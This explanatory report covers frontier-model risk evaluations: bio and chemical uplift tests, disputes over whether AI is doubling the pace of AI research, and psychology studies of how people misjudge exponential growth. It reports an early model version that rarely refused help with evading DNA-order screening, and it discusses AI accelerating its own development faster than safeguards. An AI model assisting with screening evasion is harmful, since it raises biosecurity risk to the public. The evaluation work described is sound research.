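| Test | Threshold | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | 0.221, the expert average | 0.58 |
| Evading DNA-order screening | CB-1 | all 10 pathogens with at least one method | 1 of 10 |
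| RNA prediction and design | CB-2 | above the 75th percentile of 57 specialists | exceeded |
| Predicting which viral shells will assemble | CB-2 | better than a standard protein model | exceeded |

The model scored below the threshold on one of the CB-1 tests and passed the threshold on both CB-2 tests, yet Anthropic placed it above CB-1 and below CB-2. Anthropic regards the CB-2 tests as early indicators of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for novel weapons work. It also doubts the screening test, because the automatic grader can pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that might.

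Anthropic relied more on people who had worked with the model. Biology experts gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. Nobody rated it at the level of a world-leading expert. Reviewers said it rarely produced new ideas, reassured users about real obstacles, and presented guesses as precise figures. A novice would probably miss these errors, and a team with an expert who can catch them has less need for the model to act as one.

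An exercise on a harmless problem was less reassuring. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Five teams are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that a model can already make up for some missing expertise at the planning stage.

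An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees that Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to have reached CB-2, but objects that the decision depends on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts. It also suggests that the RNA test understated the model's ability, because it estimates that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. It criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

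The position of the CB-2 threshold also matters because some models are close to it. When Anthropic released the earlier Mythos 5, it judged the model to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then changed the threshold in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to be significant help to such attackers and is now the ability to substitute for scarce experts. A model that makes an expert team much faster without replacing anyone could meet the old threshold but not the new one. Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 report, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5.5 above CB-1 and below CB-2.

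### Reporting mixed results for GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's independent assessment, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026), describes the model's progress test by test rather than as one percentage. It found "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change".

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra and almost three times the expert baseline of 21.6%. It improved modestly on questions about human pathogens but did worse than before on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge. When SecureBio asked it to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers describing them, its results ranged from 78% to 107% of the published baselines. It scored 69.8% on evading DNA-order screening, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

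Averaging these changes would give a figure close to zero and hide both the gain in virology and the loss in molecular biology. Reporting "280% of expert performance" would be accurate for the virology test, where specialists do poorly, but readers couldn't tell from that figure whether the model had changed since the previous version.

SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its knowledge-test scores and reports refusals separately. Capability scores alone would not have shown the most important change, which was a drop in refusals. With OpenAI's external filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help with evading DNA screening, while earlier models tested before release had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request.

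### Do tests exaggerate the danger, or do trials lag behind?

People who think that tests exaggerate the danger can cite the 2025 trial, in which expert-level scores did not lead to more completed work. Test questions come from experts and use technical terms, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. Participants' experience supports this. Between the second week and the eighth, those with models came to find them less helpful, while those without came to think that models would have helped them more. Developers also see a gap between tests and laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, because benchmarks built on images chosen for publication may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

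The other reading is that the tests detect real progress and the trials are too slow to keep up with it. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that the trial took four people more than a year of focused work. The strongest evidence for this reading is that 2026 models give better advice on the points where participants went wrong. The small gains in partial progress also fit this reading, since people who get further with a weak model may finish with a better one.

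Both readings can be true. The tests overstated how much mid-2025 models would help novices, and the trial probably understates how much 2026 models would. The evidence for the second claim is weaker because it comes from the quality of the advice, not from watching people use it. In 2025, more than half of the people with the right materials and method still failed, and it is unknown how many would fail if a 2026 model helped them through the laboratory work.

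A new trial could answer this, and Active Site, which ran the first one, calls for repeating such studies regularly in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. The main obstacle is that each trial needs new participants and months of work, whereas an existing benchmark can be used to test every new model. Money is less of a problem. METR puts the first trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Between trials, researchers can give new models the questions whose answers misled participants in the last one, which would show within days whether the advice had improved.

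## How quickly can "below the threshold" stop being true?

The laboratory trial took more than a year to run, and newer models were out before its results appeared. A developer's statement that it is below a threshold can go out of date much sooner. In its September 22, 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic said its internal measures showed no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. About six weeks later, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold that such an acceleration would trigger.

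### A threshold for speed

Most capability thresholds describe what a model can do, but Anthropic's threshold for AI research describes how fast its models are improving. The concern is that AI able to speed up its own development could outrun researchers' efforts to build safeguards. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version of the company's safety policy that took effect in July 2026. The company meets the threshold when both of these are true:

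1. It observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had argued differently, relying partly on a survey about model use. In May, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The August Risk Report used a threshold that such a speed-up could meet, which the technology news site SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic concluded that it had not yet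 met this threshold, but was less confident than before.

The published version of the August report gave readers little sense of how close Anthropic was to the threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speed-up just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall speed-up was plausibly above 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold, in which case "not yet met" was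 wrong when Anthropic wrote it.

Estimates continued to rise in the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the speed-up implied by the Opus 5.5 report at 1.5 or more, and the one implied by a later report on a Haiku model at about 1.7. METR's figure in November was 1.9. The last increase came from adding recent internal models to the trend, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 doesn't mean that research at Anthropic sped up by a quarter in six weeks. Because a pace is estimated from many months of releases, one or two strong models can change the estimate noticeably, and outsiders may not know that those models exist.

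### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the most detailed outside study of the question. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study's method and figures.

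METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is a judgement about all the evidence, although Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval.

The statistical estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2, so the index can't show whether the company's rate of progress had at least doubled.

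When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, they covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to share its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. METR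 adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

### Do the statements contradict each other?

Several of the public statements use the number two, but they compare different things.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic: research is faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 | Research with AI against the same research without it |
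| September 22 | Anthropic: no sustained twofold acceleration | Recent pace on internal measures against the earlier pace |
| Early November | Anthropic: "may imminently meet" the threshold | The near future against the policy's two conditions |
| November 5 | METR: about twice as fast | Progress since October 2025 against March 2024 to October 2025 |
| November 6 | Cotra: the threshold appears to have been crossed | METR's findings against the policy's two conditions |

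The comparison in the first row comes from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which reports that Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. That could be true even if METR's figure is right, because METR guesses that AI accounts for only about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has gone from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2, so AI would be making progress only 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

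The policy uses a different baseline, the *fastest* sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate between March 2024 and October 2025 was 20% above its average, then 1.9 times the average is only about 1.6 times the fastest rate. But AI was already helping with some research by 2025. If progress was slower before that help began, the right multiple is higher than 1.9.

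Anthropic's September and November statements are also compatible. A company whose measured speed-up is a little under twofold can truthfully report no sustained doubling and then warn that one may be close.

Cotra and Anthropic do disagree about whether the company meets the same two conditions. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons that progress is about twice as fast and that AI is probably the main cause. The policy's wording helps this argument because it counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. But METR measured well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities, and METR is unsure how closely the two are linked. The public evidence supports "at or near the threshold" better than either "crossed" or "not crossed".

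### Did AI cause the speed-up?

The second condition depends on what caused the acceleration, and the public evidence on that is thinner. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI is responsible for most of it now. It calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons behind the attribution.

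nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short notes opened that year, offered a rival explanation after METR's report came out. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time. Their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same one-off gain arriving later. OpenAI's progress stayed on a roughly straight line after its speed-up. If Anthropic's does too, that would favour this explanation, whereas a pace that keeps rising would favour AI assistance.

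The data could also reflect a single large jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and this fits the data quite well. A jump raises the year's average pace but doesn't continue, so on this account the company is still below a sustained doubling. These are one forum user's informal refits, made with an AI model's help and with some models left out. They show how much the answer depends on which line is drawn through a small number of points.

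### How faster research could speed itself up

If AI is the main cause, the acceleration could reinforce itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages. Better models do more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

Cotra uses the same loop in reverse to estimate how much AI must already be helping researchers:

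- *From overall progress to algorithms.* Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. Compute growth hasn't sped up, so algorithms must account for all the extra progress. If they supplied half of the earlier growth, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
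- *From algorithms to labour.* Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, and the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Algorithms that improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore require 4 to 9 times as much labour.
- *Harder problems.* Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside.

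The second step is very sensitive to the assumed relationship between labour and pace. If the pace rose with the cube root of labour instead, tripling the pace would take 27 times as much labour, which would be a reason to doubt that AI labour was the whole explanation.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. This is weak support, since METR's May review cited METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Kwa (2026) instead started from the amount of code produced. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Code, labour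 and progress are different quantities, so code could increase eightfold and labour tenfold while progress only doubles.

Cotra extrapolates that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. She calls this extrapolation naive. It assumes that better models will keep speeding up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. The table uses invented rates to show how much the result depends on this assumption. Each column gives the months needed for one more "old year", the amount of progress that used to take twelve months, starting from a pace of 2.

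| After each old year of progress | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pace stays the same | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 months |
| The pace rises by 20% | 6 | 5 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 19 months |
| The pace doubles | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 11 months |

In the last row, the times shrink so quickly that the extrapolation fits any number of years of progress at the old pace into twelve months, which is impossible in practice. All three rows start at the same pace, so a forecaster who knows only that progress is now twice as fast can't tell which row applies. The forecaster also needs evidence about how the pace changes as models improve.

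### Possible bottlenecks

Davidson thinks METR's findings strongly support an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately support the idea that progress would then keep accelerating.

The main doubt is that experiments need computing power, so extra labour might make little difference unless compute grows faster too. Davidson argues that a doubling driven by labour, without faster growth in compute, rules out this strong version of the objection. But a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, which he considers the most plausible version. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs to discover or benefit from them.

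This argument assumes that AI labour caused the speed-up. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic has not yet shown that more labour can double progress on a fixed supply of compute. Davidson notes that progress did get faster, so a sceptic about AI's role should conclude that a given amount of research effort yields more progress than people thought, which also strengthens the loop. A one-off gain from a new training method would strengthen it less than a lasting change. In a revised version six days later, Davidson added that his conclusions depend on taking METR's report "at face value" and that the speed-up might come from more help with coding than expected.

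METR had been similarly unsure before its visit to Anthropic. In July, METR (2026) listed shortages of data, training compute, computing power for running models, and experiments as reasons why an acceleration might not last. It did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The greatest uncertainty was how much algorithmic progress would speed up as models improved. The November assessment could have reduced this uncertainty for outsiders, but Anthropic's redactions include the details of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but readers must take that judgement on trust.

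Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even without a runaway loop. A forecast error equal to six months of progress at the earlier pace, for example, would then matter after only two to three months.

### How many research tasks can OpenAI's agents complete?

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI reported a different measure, the share of research tasks that its agents complete without human help. OpenAI estimates that for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

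The average covers very different kinds of work. OpenAI puts its agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, but at only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A shift in the mix of tasks can therefore change the average even if the agents stay the same. If these were the only two kinds of work, an average of 46% would mean that 39% of the tasks were monitoring, and raising that share to 60% would lift the average to 57%. The average can also fall, because researchers who come to trust their agents may give them harder tasks.

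On an S-curve, the odds of success are a better measure of growth in ability than the success rate. As the success rate rose from 23% to 46% over seven months, the odds rose by a factor of almost 2.9. If the odds keep rising at that pace on the same mix of tasks, agents will complete about 71% of them by May 2027.

A 46% completion rate doesn't measure how much of a researcher's job an agent can do, because researchers also decide which tasks are worth doing, notice when a result is wrong and run projects that last for months. If the agent had to complete ten of these tasks in a row, with independent failures and nobody to correct them, it would succeed about once in 2,400 attempts.

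It also doesn't mean that researchers save 46% of their time. Suppose tasks of this length take up half of a researcher's week. If agents complete 46% of them, the researcher saves 23% of the week and works 1.3 times as fast. If checking each attempt takes a sixth as long as doing the task, the speed-up falls to about 1.2. Even if agents completed all of these tasks and needed no checking, the researcher would only work twice as fast, because the other half of the week's work would still take as long as before.

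But this calculation counts only work the researcher would have done anyway. Agents can also run many tasks at once, including experiments that nobody had time for, and a researcher who can quickly recognise good results can discard the failures. Research can therefore speed up a lot while agents still fail at many tasks. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, even though the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

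## How do people misjudge growth, proportions and thresholds, and what helps?

Someone who learns that models' time horizons double every four months still has to work out what that means for next year, and most people have poor intuitions about such growth. Psychologists and economists have studied how people extend a trend, compare steps on a scale and respond to a danger whose threshold is unknown. Their experiments used pollution, epidemics, fuel and climate, not AI test results, so applying the findings to AI is an inference that is safer for some findings than for others.

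### Exponential growth bias

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to judge compounding growth as if it added the same amount each period. They showed people a short, fast-growing series, such as yearly values of a pollution index, and asked them to continue it by intuition. In some versions, two-thirds of participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

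Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the example of a series that runs 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1971 to 1975. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the 1980 value should be about 22,000. In their formula for the results of the 1975 study, people continue a series that grows by a factor of e^*b* each year as if it grew by a factor of *α*e^(*βb*). For most people, *β* was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, while *α* was 1 or slightly more.

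In the example, *b* is 1. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.2, a person would multiply by 1.2 instead of 2.7 each year and predict about 400 for 1980. With *α* at 1.1, the prediction would be about 650. Straight-line growth would produce a similar answer, since adding the last increase, 93, five more times gives 613.

A longer record does not seem to help people extrapolate growth, as Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) concluded in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. People do better when the series is inverted so that it falls instead of rising. Population growth, for example, can be shown as a fall in the land available per person, and a rise in crime as a fall in the time between crimes. When 35 students in Utrecht worked with falling series, the median *β* rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter extrapolated correctly. A falling series has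 already covered most of its range, and the answer must lie between the last number and zero, so there is less room for a huge error.

The gain was smaller with graphs. Timmers and Wagenaar asked another 27 students whether a rising or a falling curve would reach the edge of the chart first. In each pair, one curve started steeply and flattened out, while the other started slowly and got steeper. Both would have reached the edge at the same point, but 67% of the answers picked the curve that flattened out.

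In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and objects that researchers cite it more and more. Other teams have since found the bias with different people and tasks, so the evidence that it exists doesn't depend on that study. The values of *α* and *β* are less certain, and nobody should use them to correct a reader's guess about AI.

### Growth rates, doubling times and deadlines

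Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 students at Swiss universities for the bias in March 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown. None of them studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The students read about a country with 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26% a day, or doubling every three days. After 30 days, the country would have about a million cases. Each student saw one of four versions of the problem and answered without a calculator.

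| Information | Question | Share who underestimated growth | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily growth rate | Cases after 30 days | 90% | 15,000 |
| Doubling time | Cases after 30 days | 67% | 256,000 |
| Daily growth rate | Days until 1 million cases | 42% | 30 (correct) |
| Doubling time | Days until 1 million cases | 21% | 30 (correct) |

If the disease had added 26% of the original 974 cases every day, the country would have had about 8,600 cases after 30 days. The median answer of 15,000 is much closer to that than to a million. A doubling time makes the problem easier because a person can count ten doublings in 30 days, which multiply the number of cases by about 1,000. Two-thirds of the students who had the doubling time still guessed too low.

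Asking for a date helped most, though part of the improvement comes from measuring the error in days, since being wrong by a factor of two about the number of cases means being wrong by only three days about the date. The median can also be correct when most students are wrong, because guesses that are too early and too late can balance.

People who misjudge growth also misjudge the benefit of slowing it. Schonger and Sele asked students how many cases a country would avoid in 30 days if protective measures cut growth from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer was about 985,000. The median answer was 8,600 among students given the growth rates, less than a hundredth of the true benefit, and 82,000 among those given the doubling times. When the question was how many days the measures would gain, the median was 60 days with growth rates and 50 with doubling times, and the correct answer was 50.

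Knowing about the bias did not stop the students from showing it. In a second paper on the same experiment, *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) report that among students given growth rates and asked to estimate case numbers, 83% thought most of the others had guessed too low, and 90% had done so themselves. Among those given doubling times, 91% thought most of the others had guessed too low, and 67% had done so themselves. *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, a study that paid participants for good answers, found that people strongly overestimate their own accuracy on such problems.

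The two Swiss papers share their data, so they count as one test of doubling times. The bias itself has much broader support. By February 2022, Berg, Lungu and colleagues had found about a dozen studies of it for infectious diseases alone, although they judged the methods too different to combine the results statistically (*Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, 2022).

### Short instructions and intermediate steps

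*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020. The researchers first asked participants to guess the number of US cases on each of the past five days. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated growth over the period by 45.7%. Participants were not simply complacent about the virus, since they overestimated the earlier case counts. A reader could similarly overrate today's AI models and underrate next year's.

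In another of the studies, some participants first read three sentences explaining that many people forget that the virus spreads faster each day, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates showed less bias, and they supported social distancing more than people who had read nothing (*p* = 0.019). Some of the effect may come from learning the doubling time, which the other group was not told.

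Lammers and colleagues removed this difference in their last study by giving everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. Some participants directly estimated the number of cases 15 days later. The others worked up to it in three-day steps, and their final estimates were about 2.7 times as high (*p* < 0.0001). They also supported distancing and a lockdown more (*p* = 0.024). The evidence is very strong for the effect on estimates but weaker for the effect on attitudes, and what people support in a survey may differ from what they do.

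Instructions failed in the 1970s, and Schonger and Sele describe the later evidence on teaching as mixed. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people learned more readily in March 2020 because the subject was in the news and affected them personally. A short explanation might help readers of an AI company's model report less, because they have seldom seen a model's abilities change their own lives from one week to the next.

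People also misjudge accumulating totals. According to *Reducing the Linear Perception of Nonlinearity* (Dutt and Gonzalez, 2011), people assume that a total follows the same shape as the flow into it. They may therefore expect carbon dioxide in the air to level off when emissions do, although it keeps rising as long as more goes in than comes out. People could make the same mistake about the pace of AI research. If the pace doubled and then held steady, someone could mistake a flat graph of the pace for a plateau in what models can do, even though models would still be gaining two years' worth of progress at the old rate every year.

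### Do logarithmic charts help?

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended linear trends precisely but underestimated exponential ones. A logarithmic scale, which shows exponential growth as a straight line, reduced the error, but readers also have to understand what the line means.

In spring 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed 2,000 US residents a chart of COVID-19 deaths, using a linear scale for half of them and a logarithmic scale for the other half (*The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). About 84% of the linear group correctly answered a basic question about when deaths had risen more, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. The logarithmic group also made less accurate predictions. They predicted more deaths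 but were less worried, according to the results quoted in Mother Jones' *Chart Trivia* (2020). In their own summary of the study, the researchers call on the media and government agencies to use linear charts (*The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, 2020).

In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) reached almost the opposite conclusion. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented outbreaks and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. For the slower outbreaks, guesses were more accurate on logarithmic charts. Guesses were worst on linear charts whose axis went up to 10,000, which made the early growth look almost flat. A chart might need an axis that tall if it also showed a more advanced outbreak elsewhere. Changing the range of the axis made no difference on the logarithmic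 charts.

These volunteers had read an explanation of logarithmic scales before they started. The invented outbreaks also kept growing fast until day 30, whereas deaths in the United States were already slowing in late April, so extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart of those deaths would have given too high a prediction.

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that the conflict came from the questions asked. They gave 95 students in Vilnius a chart of invented COVID-19 cases in three countries, drawn on one of the two scales, and asked them to read it and predict from it.

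| Task | Correct with linear chart | Correct with logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Predict which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

In the first row, a logarithmic scale misled many students. They answered 500 for a point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, which on this scale means about 300. When the students predicted the number of cases on day 10, those with the linear chart guessed too low and those with the logarithmic chart guessed too high. Computer science students did no better than language students at first, but they gained more from a short lesson, which reduced the errors on both scales.

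So linear charts seem better for reading off what has happened, and logarithmic charts for recognising an early trend, if the reader has had them explained. This combined pattern comes from one small study, but it fits both earlier results. Neither scale removes the bias, as Ryan and Evers (2021) found that participants generally underpredicted growth with both. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-Growth Prediction Bias and Compliance with Safety Measures*, found less bias when they replaced a graph with the raw numbers.

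The effect on opinions is harder to predict. In Romano and colleagues' experiment, the group shown the linear chart was more worried about the virus but less supportive of keeping non-essential businesses closed. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement* (Sevi and colleagues, 2020) found no effect on support for that policy in Canada. So a chart that improves readers' forecasts may not change their views on what to do, or may change them in an unexpected direction.

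### When is it reasonable to expect slower growth?

In most of these experiments, the correct answer assumed that growth would continue at the stated rate. *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022) points out that real growth often levels off. A forecaster who expects an outbreak to slow down may therefore be using good judgement. Hullman (2025) argues more generally that researchers can call a decision biased only if the information they gave participants defines a best response. A question meets this requirement if it states a growth rate and asks for the result of that rate after 30 days, but not if it gives five years of time horizons and asks about the sixth, because nobody knows whether the trend will hold.

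People can also estimate the same kind of growth differently depending on what is growing. *Exponential growth estimations and cognitive biases* reports three experiments with 2,836 people, who gave different estimates for coronavirus infections and recoveries. The difference was unrelated to how worried they were about the virus. Estimates may also differ between an AI ability that people welcome and one that they fear, but these experiments did not test that.

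The experiments are most relevant to quantities that compound, as time horizons have so far. Test scores follow an S-curve, so someone who extends the current pace will predict too late a date for a high score if the model is near the bottom of the curve, and too early a date if it is in the middle. A general warning that people underestimate exponential growth would improve the first forecast and worsen the second.

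### Equal steps on an unequal scale

People also make mistakes when nothing is growing. In *The MPG Illusion*, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll (2008) asked people to choose between two plans to save fuel in a town with 100 cars that get 15 miles per gallon and 100 that get 34. Each car travels 10,000 miles a year. One plan replaces the first group with cars that get 19 miles per gallon, and the other replaces the second group with cars that get 44.

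Upgrading a car from 15 to 19 miles per gallon saves about 140 gallons a year, while upgrading from 34 to 44 saves about 67, even though a gain of ten looks better than a gain of four. Only about a quarter of the participants who saw miles per gallon chose the upgrade that saved more fuel. When other participants saw the same cars described in gallons per 100 miles, nearly two-thirds chose it.

Fuel use is distance divided by miles per gallon, so each extra mile per gallon saves less fuel than the one before. Participants assumed that equal increases in miles per gallon save equal amounts of fuel. Ola Svenson has found the same error in judgements of speed and time. On a ten-mile trip, going from 20 to 30 miles per hour saves ten minutes, and going from 60 to 70 saves less than a minute and a half, but people underestimate the first saving and overestimate the second. Hunt Allcott found signs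 of the error about fuel in a national survey of American consumers. Since the 2013 model year, fuel-economy labels on new cars in the United States have shown gallons per 100 miles alongside miles per gallon.

This finding carries over to test scores more easily than the epidemic studies do, because in both cases readers assume that equal steps on one scale mean equal steps on another. With miles per gallon, the steps at the bottom of the scale matter most, while in the ten-step attack described earlier, those near the top do. Readers therefore can't correct the mistake by always giving more weight to the same end of the scale. They need the score converted into the thing they care about, as gallons per 100 miles converts efficiency into fuel used. For many AI tests, nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

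Evidence on "percent complete" figures comes from online surveys, which often use a bar to show respondents how far they have got. Ana Villar, Mario Callegaro and Yongwei Yang (2013) combined 32 experiments on such bars. Bars that moved at a constant speed did not significantly reduce the number of people who gave up. Bars that moved quickly at first and slowly later kept more people in the survey, while bars that started slowly led more to quit. Respondents seem to have judged how much was left in proportion to their early progress. Readers of an AI report may be more careful, because the respondents had little other information and a wrong guess would waste a few minutes at most.

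Numbered levels are easy to misread in the same way. NASA rates the maturity of a technology from 1 to 9. The levels are ranked descriptions, from basic principles to a system that has worked in space, and moving up one level can take weeks or many years, so level 6 does not mean two-thirds of the way to level 9. This warning is based on how engineers define the scale, not on experiments with readers. It also applies to the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's framework, which have an order but no measured distance between them.

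Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022), in *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, found in four studies that people have trouble representing large sums in government budgets, even though a billion is a thousand times a million. Readers may have the same trouble with very small numbers, such as telling a one-in-10,000 chance of a finished attack from a one-in-a-million chance, though the first is 100 times as likely.

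### What happens when nobody knows where the danger begins?

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested how groups behave near a dangerous threshold. Participants played in groups of ten with real money, which each could keep or contribute to preventing a disaster that would cost everyone in the group. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

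When players knew that 150 contributions would prevent the disaster, most groups contributed enough. They did about as well when they knew the threshold but were unsure how much the disaster would cost. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed and disaster was almost certain. Groups still agreed on collective goals but didn't contribute enough to meet them.

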